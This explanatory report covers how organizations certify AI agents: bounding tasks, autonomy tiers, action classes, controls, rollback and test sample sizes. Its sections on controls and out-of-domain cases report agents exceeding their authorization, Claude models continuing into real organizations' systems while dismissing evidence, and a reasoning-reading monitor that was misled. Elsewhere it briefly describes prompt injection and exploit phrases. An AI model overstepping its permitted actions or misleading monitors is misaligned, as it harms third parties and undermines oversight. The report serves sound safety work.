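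Agents may also pass parts of a job to other agents, called sub-agents. One might look up an account, another prepare a payment and a third submit it, so that the group moves money although no single agent can. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add that the original intent can fade as a request passes down such a chain, because each agent complies with anything that does not clearly break a rule.

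A certificate applies only to the tools and sub-agents that an agent was tested with, so changing them weakens it. The shop can limit the refund agent to four tools and retest it before adding a fifth. But fixing the tools of an agent that looks after customers would partly defeat its purpose, because the next customer's problem may need a tool that nobody expected.

Hostile messages make performance statistics less reliable. Road users can be careless or aggressive, but few study a car's software to fool it. AI agents read text from strangers, some of whom hide instructions in it, which is called prompt injection. Stein notes that agents that can browse the open web are more likely to encounter such instructions, and that agents can act on them only if they have the tools to do so.

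Suppose the refund agent wrongly accepts any request containing an unusual phrase, which appears in one out of 10,000 honest requests. A road hazard that rare would stay rare, but a cheat who discovers the phrase can put it in every request and share it with others. The error rate that the shop measured on honest customers then no longer applies. The $50 limit helps only a little, because 1,000 false claims for $49 cost $49,000, so the shop also needs limits per customer and per day. An agent with a broad job and many tools has more weaknesses for an attacker to find, and the possible loss is harder to cap.

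### Measuring how complex a domain is

*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to compare driving with open-ended tasks. It separates the complexity any agent would face in a domain from the complexity that depends on a particular agent's skills. It then estimates three properties. Dimensionality is the size of the problem, sparsity is how rare the successful routes through it are, and diversity includes how hard it is to tell good choices from bad ones.

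For games, one of their estimates of dimensionality is

log₁₀(*bᵈ*) = *d* × log₁₀ *b*

where *b* is the number of choices at each turn and *d* is the number of turns. A refund agent that chooses among four actions at each of three steps has 4³, or 64, possible sequences. An agent with 50 tools that takes 20 steps has about 10³⁴. The shop could test all 64 sequences and only a tiny fraction of the others.

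The number of possible sequences does not by itself determine how hard a task is to certify. Chess also has far too many sequences to test, but programs play it very well and the result of each game is clear. Customer care is harder to certify partly because of what Doctor and colleagues call diversity, since good and bad choices can look alike for a long time. The formula also leaves out the cost of each action and the wording of each message. It is more useful for comparing two versions of a job than for setting a pass mark.

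Their most useful point for the shop is that a complex environment can contain a simple task. A self-driving car may be among thousands of different objects, but most of them do not matter if its task is to move forward one meter. Similarly, both of the shop's jobs involve the same unpredictable customers, but the refund job requires dealing with only a small part of their lives.

### Cutting the work into pieces

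This suggests that most of the difficulties could be addressed by dividing the open-ended job into bounded decisions and certifying those. Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule they call "contract-first decomposition", under which nobody hands over a task until there is a precise way to verify its outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complicated to verify, the system keeps dividing the task until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated software test.

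Much of customer care could be certified piece by piece. Tracking a parcel, correcting an address and replacing a broken item are common requests with checkable results. A shop that certified an AI agent on a dozen such tasks might automate most of its daily requests without certifying the agent for customer care as a whole.

But splitting a job into separately tested tasks leaves out some valuable work. Suppose 200 customers return the same kettle in a month and an agent handles every refund correctly. A good employee would suspect a dangerous fault and stop selling the kettle. The agent's task doesn't include this, and the omission wouldn't show up in its perfect score on refunds. The shop can add a task that looks for patterns in returns, but only after someone has thought of it.

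Someone also has to divide the open-ended task into narrower ones. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish agents that carry out narrow specifications from agents with authority to break down a goal and pursue the parts. If the agent decides whether an angry customer needs a refund or a replacement, it is still making an open-ended decision, which certificates for refunds and replacements do not cover. A person or a fixed set of rules can make that choice instead, though this sacrifices some speed and flexibility.

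A system made of reliable stages can still be unreliable as a whole. Bensalem and colleagues combine guarantees for separate stages using a standard bound from probability theory. If each of *n* stages fails with probability at most *q*, the chance that all of them succeed is at least 1 − *nq*. For 20 stages that each succeed 99% of the time, the bound guarantees only an 80% chance that all succeed. Even this figure assumes that each stage receives the kind of input it was tested on. If a refund stage was tested on accurate order records, its guarantee doesn't apply when an earlier stage supplies the wrong order.

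Each piece also needs its own description, tests and monitoring, which may take more work than a small or rare task justifies. Dividing a task therefore suits frequent work with clear results. The shop should not present the certificates for the pieces as a certificate for the whole task.

### Roads are open-ended too

Another reply is that the comparison makes driving look simpler than it is. Cars keep encountering new rare events, and some limits on driving do depend on meaning. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could fail to recognize construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its cars, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Some had entered closed freeway lanes,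 and some had not stayed stopped when a police officer gave a hand signal, which a car has to understand as well as see.

Bad weather can also disrupt a robotaxi service even when the company expects it. On November 18, 2026, Waymo paused its Bay Area service after cars stalled on flooded streets. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company had tracked the storm and already reduced its fleet.

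These cases show that certification does not require a complete list of what might happen. Bensalem and colleagues argue that nobody can list an agent's possible failures at design time, so testing alone cannot establish that the agent is safe. The same is true of driverless cars, and an organization can respond as vehicle authorities did, with safety cases and continued reporting.

The reply still leaves a difference in purpose between driving and open-ended tasks. Even in a flood or at a roadblock, everyone agrees that a car should avoid hurting people and then get out of the way. Removing part of a car's domain is also fairly simple. Waymo said in June that its service was operating as normal on surface streets, which can be found on a map, but no map shows where "look after our customers" becomes unsafe. The reply shows that a bounded task can tolerate surprises, but not that an unbounded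 task can be certified.

### Errors that someone can undo

Some agent tasks are easier to delegate than driving because a mistake can be undone, unlike a collision, or caught before it does harm. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, and automated tests can check new code before anyone uses it. Tomašev and colleagues note that when verification is strong enough, as with a formal proof, the person delegating does not need to trust the agent.

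Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, and that 80% of all sampled calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. This is good evidence that mistakes in much of agents' current work can be corrected. But Claude, Anthropic's own model, made the classifications, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. Anthropic also examined each call in isolation, so it could not tell whether several harmless steps were harmful in combination.

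A reversible error can still do lasting damage if nobody notices it. The shop can pay a wrongly refused customer a day later, but only because that customer complains. If it pays someone by mistake, it may never get the money back, although it can easily absorb a $50 loss. Decisions that can be reversed need less certification when a reliable check finds errors quickly, but the shop then has to test the check as carefully as the agent.

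### A test for whether a task can be bounded

Tomašev and colleagues suggest describing a task by traits such as how verifiable, reversible, subjective and uncertain it is, and how long it lasts. These traits and the differences from driving lead to five questions an organization can ask before it pays for testing.

| Question | Refunds up to $50 | "Look after our customers" |
|---|---|---|
| Do competent people, working separately, agree on which cases belong to the task? | Mostly, if the policy lists exceptions | No |
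| Can someone tell whether a decision was right, at a bearable cost and before the next increase in authority? | Yes, by rechecking a sample | Rarely |
| Is there a cap on the loss from one decision and from a long run of bad ones? | Yes, with daily and customer limits | No |
| Can the agent stop at any step and leave something that a person can take over? | Yes, if payment comes last and the agent can confirm it | Often not |
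| Can the tools and sub-agents stay fixed while the certificate lasts? | Yes | Only by narrowing the job |

The shop can try the first question in an afternoon by giving two experienced employees the same 100 customer messages and asking each to mark the ones the refund agent should handle. If they disagree about 15, the shop should rewrite the policy before it tests the agent, because those 15 don't yet have a correct answer to test against.

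Engineers can often turn a "no" to one of the last three questions into a "yes" by adding a spending cap, reordering the steps or locking the list of tools. A "no" to either of the first two is more serious, because controls can't supply a missing standard of correctness. The shop then has to define a smaller task that passes or keep a person in charge of the decision. The agent can still read every complaint and suggest how to look after the customer, as long as an employee decides what to do.

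## Describing the agent's domain, its permitted actions and its level of authority

When a task passes those five questions, someone has to write the claim that testers will check. "The agent handles refunds safely" is too vague, because a tester can't tell from it which refunds to try, what the agent may do with them or what would count as a failure. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* sets out a detailed method for writing testable claims. The paper is a working draft by Mike Hsu, who once ran the US agency that supervises national banks, and five colleagues. They designed the method for banks but think other industries could use the same structure if their own experts described the domains.

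### The claim as a formula

Hsu and colleagues write the scope of a claim as

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

*D* is one deployment, meaning a particular model version with its instructions, tools, credentials and owner. *T* is the autonomy tier, or level of authority, and *O* is the operational design domain. *A*⁺ is the set of action classes that the agent may take, and *A*⁻ is the set that it may not. *C*, the control envelope, is the set of safeguards around the agent, such as spending caps, approval steps and logs. The full claim is that this deployment works reliably at this level of authority and in this domain, taking permitted actions and no prohibited ones, as long as these safeguards are running.

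The claim about the agent's domain is false if the agent continues with a case outside it. The claim about its permitted actions is false if its credentials would let it act outside *A*⁺, even if it has never tried. The claim about controls is false if a spending cap appears in the documents but not in the running software. A claim that people approve the agent's actions is false if they accept everything without looking.

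### Five tiers

The tiers adapt the SAE levels of driving automation to office work. Like those levels, each tier depends on what the system does and who takes over when it cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but cannot act | None needed, since a person does the work | Drafts a summary that an analyst publishes |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person | Drafts one email to a client |
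| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person, throughout | Fills in a loan application, pausing before each change to the bank's records |
| T3 | Handles the whole task within limits and asks for help when unsure or when a listed hazard appears | A person, after a handoff | Closes low-scoring trading alerts and escalates the rest |
| T4 | Acts within limits without approval, while software blocks everything else | The system, by reaching a tested safe state | Approves or declines card payments in milliseconds |

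Another status, U (for "unprofiled"), applies when nobody has specified the agent's limits, its fallback or the actions it may take. A bank that finds such an agent should fix the description, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

Hsu and colleagues point out that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a lower-tier T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable. The person who takes over from a T3 agent may have had nothing to do for weeks before a difficult case arrives.

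### Writing the domain

For a bank's agent, the domain covers the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. Tiers and action classes come from fixed lists, but each organization has to write its own domains. Dentists could write similar domains under *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, which ties its levels to a "clinical operating domain". For example, an AI tool that marks up X-rays may support only one task within a defined workflow.

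It helps to write next to each condition how to tell when it no longer holds, because otherwise people can only hope that it still does. "Retail customers only" is easy to check because the bank's records include the customer type. The records have no field for "No sign of terrorist financing", so someone has to build and test a way to detect the signs.

### Twelve classes of action

Hsu and colleagues sort an agent's actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo.

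| Class | Example | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up transactions | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyze | Calculate a score | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo | Fully |
| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest an outcome | Fully |
| A5 Write internally | Add a case note | Yes |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partly |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hardly |
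| A8 Make a bounded transaction | Block a card | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it adds to other risks |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | It multiplies the agent's powers |

The order also reflects consequences, so blocking a card comes after sending an email even though a block is easier to reverse. Reading comes first, but an agent that can read every customer's file could expose a lot of information, so the draft records the sensitivity of the data separately from the tier.

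The last column needs checking against the actual tools. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for exact restoration: there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever is undoing the action can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A refund fails the second requirement because the shop cannot take money back out of a customer's account, and an email fails the third.

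People can easily disagree about how reversible an action is. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 agent tools, graded by how reversible their actions are. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the grades with AI assistance and agreed with 75. Of the others, Sufi rated 67 harder to undo and six easier. Some differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could carry out the recovery. A good description therefore includes what undoing an action involves, who does it and how soon they must act.

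### Safeguards around the agent

The draft lists 55 controls, grouped by where they operate. Some act on the model, for instance by making it write out a plan before it acts. Others limit its tools, for instance by using a credential that can read records but not change them. The software that runs the model can add approval steps and logs, and the surrounding computer system can isolate the agent from everything it doesn't need. Further controls govern the platforms on which people build agents and the messages agents send each other. Organizations need several kinds because each catches different failures.

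Written instructions alone are a weak control. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 286 tasks that could be completed without the forbidden action, though that action was technically possible. In one task, a user let an agent consult a programming forum but did not authorize it to post there. The agent posted some of the user's code there and then reported the correct fix. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and having the models reason more made almost no difference.

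In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured violation rates of 43% to 61% for the most capable models on tasks with a tempting unauthorized shortcut. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without breaking a rule, so most of these violations were avoidable. Both groups designed their tasks to create temptation or pressure, so everyday rates may well be lower. Still, a bank that wants to prevent an action should remove the tool or credential it requires rather than rely on instructions to the agent.

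### A complete description: sorting alerts at a bank

Banks use software to flag transactions that might be money laundering. One pattern it flags is structuring, in which someone splits a large sum into small deposits to avoid a reporting threshold. An analyst investigates each alert and either closes or escalates it. Hsu and colleagues describe an agent that does the preparatory work for these investigations.

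| Part | Description |
|---|---|
| Level | T2. The agent works through an alert and recommends an outcome, and an analyst approves before anything happens to the case |
| Domain | Retail alerts for structuring and rapid movement of funds, using the bank's case system, transaction histories, customer profiles, screening data and guidance |
| Permitted actions | Read case data and policies (A1), analyze them (A2), draft a narrative (A3), recommend an outcome (A4) |
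| Prohibited actions | Close or decide a case, file a report with a regulator, notify a customer, contact a third party, freeze an account, share customer data outside the case |
| Controls | Analyst approval, read-only access to customer data, a record that preserves the evidence |
| Floors | No attempt at a prohibited decision, filing or customer contact; no invented facts; boundary detection above a set threshold; verified handling of customer data |
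| Exclusions | Trade-based laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, complex shell companies, other jurisdictions, any looser controls |
| Expiry | One month, or sooner after a material change |

A floor is a minimum requirement that the agent must meet regardless of its average result. If it writes 999 excellent narratives and invents a transaction in the next one, it fails. The rule is strict because an invented transaction could end up in a report to the authorities about an innocent customer.

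A real bank would still have to choose the threshold for boundary detection, which the example leaves open. It would also have to decide whether the agent may save its draft in the case system, since adding a case note is an A5 action and the example permits only A1 to A4. The example's list of prohibited actions omits moving funds, changing permissions and creating other agents. Software that blocks everything outside *A*⁺ would stop these actions, but a tester who worked only from the prohibited list would never try them.

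Even the agent's tier is debatable, because the example puts it at T2, while an agent that only reads, drafts and recommends seems to fit T0. The higher tier makes sense if the analyst's approval triggers the outcome, because a hasty approval then has immediate consequences. Hsu and colleagues list the consistency of such classifications among their open research questions.

### Letting the agent close alerts

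Suppose the bank also wants the agent to close alerts. If an analyst still approves each closure before the agent carries it out, the agent stays at T2. Closing alerts moves from the prohibited list to the permitted one, and the agent needs a credential that lets it make changes in the case system. Testers now have to check that the agent closes the right alert and records the right reason.

If the agent closes low-scoring alerts without approval, nearly every part of the description changes. A bank might write it like this.

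| Part | Agent only recommends | Agent also closes low-scoring alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Level | T2 | T3 for closing, T2 for the rest |
| Domain for closing | None | Score below a fixed limit, no earlier report on the customer, no listed warning sign |
| Permitted actions | A1 to A4 | A1 to A4, plus closing these alerts (part of A6) |
| Prohibited actions | Closing any case | Closing any other case, changing a score or the limit |
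| Controls | An analyst approves every outcome | Software checks the score and caps daily closures; an analyst rereads a random sample |
| Floors | No attempt to close a case | No closure of an alert with a listed warning sign |
| Fallback | The analyst, throughout | An analyst on duty, after a handoff |

The main danger is that wrong closures, like mistaken refunds, are hard to see. A wrongly closed alert leaves the queue, and the launderer won't report the mistake. Anyone could reopen the case, but without a complaint they have no reason to. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, gives a similar example of an agent that closes duplicate reports of software flaws. A person checks a sample of the closed reports every week, and if even one is genuine, approval is required again.

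### Three ways to grade authority

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the user's role. They imagine the same agent at each level, with the same tools and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI.

At Level 1, the user is an operator who does the research while the agent suggests search terms. At Level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the work and can take over any part of it. At Level 3, the user is a consultant who comments on the work while the agent leads. At Level 4, the user is an approver who supplies passwords and signs off on important steps. At Level 5, the user is an observer who can read a log and use an emergency off switch. Because only the user's role changes, the example shows that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability.

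This scale is most helpful to people designing a product, who must decide what the user sees and when to interrupt. It is less helpful for planning what happens if the agent fails at night. The tiers T0 to T4 are better for that because they require the organization to name a fallback. For example, a T3 agent with no one on duty doesn't meet the tier's description.

The third approach comes from medicine and grades each pair of task and action. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five grades: information (A0), advice (A1), execution after a person confirms (A2), bounded delegated action (A3) and adaptive autonomous management (A4). These grades are unrelated to the action classes A1 to A12.

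Responsibility changes at A2 and again at A3 on this scale. At A2, the software prepares orders that are ready to carry out, so a clinician must give informed approval for each case. From A3, it no longer needs case-by-case approval. Software that drafts an order for a blood test and software that changes a drug dose can therefore hold different grades, even if both belong to one product. This approach is the most useful for setting permissions, but it takes more work because every pair needs its own entry. Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of whether different people would assign the same grades.

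| Graded by | Most useful for | Approximate grade of the agent that recommends outcomes for alerts |
|---|---|---|
| User's role | Designing the interface | Level 4 |
| Fallback | Planning staff and failure tests | T2 |
| Task and action | Setting permissions and responsibility | A1, or A2 if the agent prepares a closure for the analyst to confirm |

A contract that specifies only a "level 4 agent" could therefore mean one that waits for approval or one that works without it. Organizations can also combine the approaches in a table with a row for each task and action, giving the tier and describing what the user does.

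### Different levels for different actions

A single level of authority for all of an agent's actions works poorly. A level strict enough for the most dangerous action requires people to approve harmless lookups, while one loose enough for lookups lets the agent delete things unsupervised.

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* avoids this by setting separate levels for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. In one example, an agent cleans up old firewall rules, which control the traffic allowed into a network. It can read the rules freely and turn off those unused for 90 days, but an engineer must approve every permanent removal. When an action combines several types, the lowest of their levels applies. For example, an agent that may close alerts without approval but needs approval to write to customers also needs it for an action that does both.

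Sources differ on whether a backup should change an action's class. In the guide, moving a phishing email into quarantine still counts as deleting it, because the saved copy may expire or the quarantine may fail. The leader can give this action more autonomy because of the backup, but its class stays the same. Waghmare and Sufi let a backup lower the class if software confirms the saved copy before each action. A team could keep the class fixed, as the guide does, and also adopt the confirmation step, since an untested backup is a poor reason to give an agent more authority.

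### Noticing that a case is outside the domain

An agent that meets a case outside its domain should stop, refuse or hand the case over. Ordinary software can check limits on the country, the amount or the type of alert, but checking limits that depend on meaning requires either the agent's judgment or a separate detector.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) takes the second route and looks for signs in a language model's internal activity that a request is out of scope. SAE stands for sparse autoencoder, a tool for studying such activity. The paper tests the method on requests near to and far from the domain. For the bank, a request for a cake recipe would be far outside the domain and easy to catch. Trade-based laundering that looks like structuring is much closer and much more important to catch, so most test cases should be of that kind. Testers should also count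 how many ordinary cases the detector hands over, because a detector could catch every out-of-scope case by rejecting everything.

Several incidents in 2026 showed the danger of relying on the agent's own judgment. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models gained access to real organizations' systems during security tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. They were not told which systems belonged to the exercise. They saw considerable evidence that the outside systems were real, but tended to dismiss or misread it in ways that justified continuing.

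Anthropic replayed parts of the most worrying case with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model was then more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model became much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the action.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in a separate test, in which it deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

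These conditions were unusual because the tests called for hacking and the models ran without their normal safeguards. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. But an agent at a bank could make the same kind of mistake if it had nearly finished a case when it found a sign that the case was outside its domain. The description should state the boundary explicitly, and software should enforce it wherever possible. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its four incidents.

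A second checker should also examine the evidence directly. One of Anthropic's experimental monitors read the models' reasoning and missed the most worrying case because that reasoning led it to conclude that the systems were simulated. At the bank, the checker should see the original alert and the agent's actions as well as the agent's explanation.

Consulting the user may also help an agent stay within its authority. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% when they didn't. This doesn't prove that asking caused the difference, since more cautious agents may ask more often. An agent also has to recognize when to ask, which Feng and colleagues treat as an open problem.

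### Designing a safe state

An agent can continue some of its work when a problem arises. Bensalem and colleagues allow for a degraded state between normal operation and a full stop. Their care-home robot may still use a poorly lit corridor if it stays below a speed limit. Similarly, if the bank's screening data became unavailable, the agent could keep collecting transaction histories but lose its permission to recommend or close.

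Stopping the model does not cancel messages the agent may have scheduled or work it may have passed to another agent. To stop the agent fully, the software should hold pending actions, stop any sub-agents and withdraw the agent's credentials before it hands over the case.

Undoing completed work is harder. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what the agent knows from what it has changed in the world. Software can always restore the agent's working memory to an earlier point, but this doesn't recall an email, and an agent with no memory of the email could send it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that the ability to reverse outside effects such as payments was even rarer. Designers have to prepare for rollback by recording what each action relied on, since otherwise nobody can trace which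 decisions a bad record affected.

*POLAR* (2026) describes a method borrowed from databases, in which systems prepare a compensating action for each step and run these actions in reverse order if the task fails. For example, if an agent reserves a replacement and then cancels the original order, recovery would first restore the order and then release the replacement. Some compensations are only partial, such as a correction sent after a mistaken email.

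Automatic recovery can also destroy other people's work. In an experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file and someone else then added to it. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the later additions. A more careful procedure merged changes to separate paragraphs and left overlapping changes unresolved. For the same reason, a bank that reopens a wrongly closed alert should keep any notes that analysts have added since.

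A stalled payment leaves the agent unsure whether to try again. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), trying again is safe if there is evidence that the first attempt never happened, if repeating the action has no further effect, or if the receiving system removes duplicates. Otherwise, the agent should record the result as unknown and wait until the receiving system can confirm what happened.

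*Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) discusses machines that act on patients' bodies, such as a robot that repositions someone in bed. Under its framework, a machine must be competent, but its authority also depends on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or compensate for it, and contain its consequences. If an action fails these criteria, the hospital should restrict, redesign or prohibit it. The framework is conceptual and still needs testing. By these criteria, the weak point in letting an agent close alerts at the bank is detecting its mistakes.

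### Common errors

Many descriptions make the domain too wide to test. A bank that defined the domain as "financial crime alerts" could test the agent mostly on structuring cases and then apply the good result to cases involving shell companies, which Hsu and colleagues list as a separate use case. The same model's results can differ greatly between fields. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), one Claude model used its tools safely in 98% of human resources tests but only 49% of software operations tests.

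A narrow domain also makes it easier to remove unnecessary tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that can look up tickets and issue refunds but cannot browse the internet or run its own code. Such an agent has few ways to do harm, even if it is badly confused.

Another error is to list what the agent may do and leave out what it may not. Blocking everything else by default is good practice, but testers still need a list of prohibited actions to know which ones to tempt the agent into. They should judge the result from the log of tool calls, since an agent can refuse in its written reply and still carry out the action.

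Descriptions of single agents can also leave out what a group of agents can do together, such as move money. Hsu and colleagues therefore want one description and one set of tests for the whole group, including the messages and credentials its members exchange.

A single agent can also cause harm by combining actions that are harmless on their own, for instance by reading private data and then visiting a web address that contains it. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule against this on recorded agent runs. Once an agent had read some data, the rule required approval for any action that could send data out, unless the destination was on an approved list. It would have paused the harmful step in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a specific action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on reading and writing. It needed only nine more approvals across 1,209 harmless runs. The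 rule caught the 11 additional attacks because it treated web visits as possible leaks, so the result depends on that assumption.

Platforms on which employees build their own agents have no single domain to describe. BNY, a large US bank, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its platform, and Stripe, a payments company, has one that offers more than a thousand skills and tools. For such platforms, Hsu and colleagues propose describing the most that any agent can do. For example, the operator might guarantee that software prevents every agent from moving funds or rising above T2, and a single agent that did either would disprove the guarantee.

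Each agent still needs its own description, which can incorporate the platform's controls by reference. The platform's guarantee covers containment, not whether an agent does its job well. It also concentrates risk, because a fault in the shared software would undermine the claims for every agent on the platform. Hsu and colleagues consider it an open problem to test such a guarantee against attacks across thousands of agents.

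## How much test evidence is enough

Testers can work out which cases to try from a written description, but how many they need depends on how much harm the organization can tolerate. Suppose the online shop receives 20,000 refund requests a year for up to $50 each, and its manager is willing to lose $5,000 a year to wrong payments. If every wrong payment costs the full $50, she can tolerate 100 of them, or 0.5% of requests. The test has to show that the agent makes a wrong payment on fewer than 0.5% of requests.

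A test sample can only estimate an agent's error rate, because a mediocre agent may be lucky. Testers therefore calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest error rate still compatible with the results at a chosen confidence level, usually 95%.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the agent's true error rate, and assume that the cases are independent, so that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. The agent gets a single case right with probability 1 − *p*, and it gets *n* cases right in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

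(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if an agent makes no errors in a test, the upper bound on its error rate is about three divided by the number of cases. If a shop's refund agent makes no errors in 300 cases, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The agent's true error rate may be far lower, but an agent that errs once in a hundred cases would still complete 300 without an error about one time in 20. To reach a bound of 0.5%, the shop needs 600 cases without an error.

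When the agent does make errors, a larger number replaces the 3. That number comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events.

| Errors found | Number in place of 3 | Cases needed for a 1% bound | Cases needed for a 0.5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 300 | 600 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 475 | 949 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 630 | 1,260 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 776 | 1,551 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 1,052 | 2,103 |

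Three errors in 1,000 cases therefore give an upper bound on the error rate of 7.75/1,000, or about 0.8%. This is stronger evidence of a low error rate than no errors in 300 cases, although a record with no errors looks better.

The manager can turn each bound into a yearly cost by multiplying it by her 20,000 requests and by the $50 each wrong payment costs. No errors in 300 cases is compatible with up to 200 wrong payments a year, costing $10,000. Three errors in 1,000 is compatible with up to about 155, costing $7,750. Both costs exceed her $5,000 limit. Her best single guess from the second test is an error rate of 0.3%, or 60 wrong payments costing $3,000. That guess is not enough to justify approving the agent, because the test may have happened to include unusually few cases the agent gets wrong.

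### Giving a good agent a fair chance

A test of 600 cases with no errors allowed is the smallest that can support a 0.5% limit, but it rejects many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% would fail it about 45% of the time. If the shop instead runs 1,551 cases and allows up to three errors, that agent passes 93% of the time. An agent whose true rate is exactly 0.5% still has only a 5% chance of passing.

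The shop must set both numbers before the test starts. Stopping as soon as the results look good, or repeating the test until the agent passes, gives a bad agent more chances to pass by luck.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for planning such a test:

*n* ≥ (*z*₁₋α √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₁₋β √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p* − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the highest acceptable error rate and *p* is the rate the testers expect. α is the risk of rejecting an agent that is as good as expected, and β is the risk of accepting one whose error rate is at the limit. The *z* values come from the normal distribution and equal 1.645 for a risk of 5%. If the shop's limit is 0.5%, the expected rate is 0.25%, and both risks are 5%, the test needs about 6,300 cases.

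That is four times as many cases as the shop needs for the agent with a 0.1% error rate. Testing is expensive when an agent is only slightly better than required, so improving the agent first may cost less. The manager could also lower the payment limit to $25, which would at least double the error rate she can tolerate.

### Different limits for different errors

A single error rate counts all mistakes equally, although a wrongful refusal is easier to correct than a wrong payment. If the agent treats an injury complaint as an ordinary refund request, a dangerous product may stay on sale. The manager might therefore set a separate limit for each kind of error.

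| Error | Tolerable number a year | Share of all requests | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal | 400 | 2% | 150 |
| Wrong payment of up to $50 | 100 | 0.5% | 600 |
| Refund to a stranger's card | 10 | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| Missed injury complaint | 1 | 0.005% | 60,000 |

The last test would take three years' worth of requests, but nearly all would have nothing to do with injuries. If about 40 requests a year mention an injury, missing one a year means missing 2.5% of injury complaints. By the rule of three, the shop needs 120 injury complaints with no miss, about as many as a random sample of 60,000 requests would contain. It can probably find them in its archive. It should mix them with ordinary requests, because an agent that hands over every request would pass a test made up only of injury complaints.

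### Harms too rare to count

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, does a similar calculation for cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Waymo's whole fleet had not quite covered 275 million miles by the end of June 2026.

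The US Federal Aviation Administration has an even stricter target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Showing this through test flights alone would take three billion hours without such an error. Regulators of dangerous technologies therefore also study how a system could fail. The US nuclear regulator, for instance, models thousands of possible failures in a reactor.

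An organization that gives an agent grave decisions has to do something similar. Testers can start by building severe scenarios. For the bank's agent that closes money-laundering alerts, they might write 200 alerts in which a warning sign is easy to overlook. If the agent closes none of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of such alerts it would wrongly close is 1.5%. If the bank receives 50 such alerts a year, it can expect to miss fewer than one a year. This evidence is limited to the kinds of scenario that somebody thought of.

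A shop can limit the damage an agent does without estimating its error rate. If the payment system stops all refunds once they reach $3,000 in a day, the shop cannot lose more than that in refunds, however badly the agent behaves. The shop still has to test the cap, but engineers can check a short piece of ordinary software much more thoroughly than they can check the agent.

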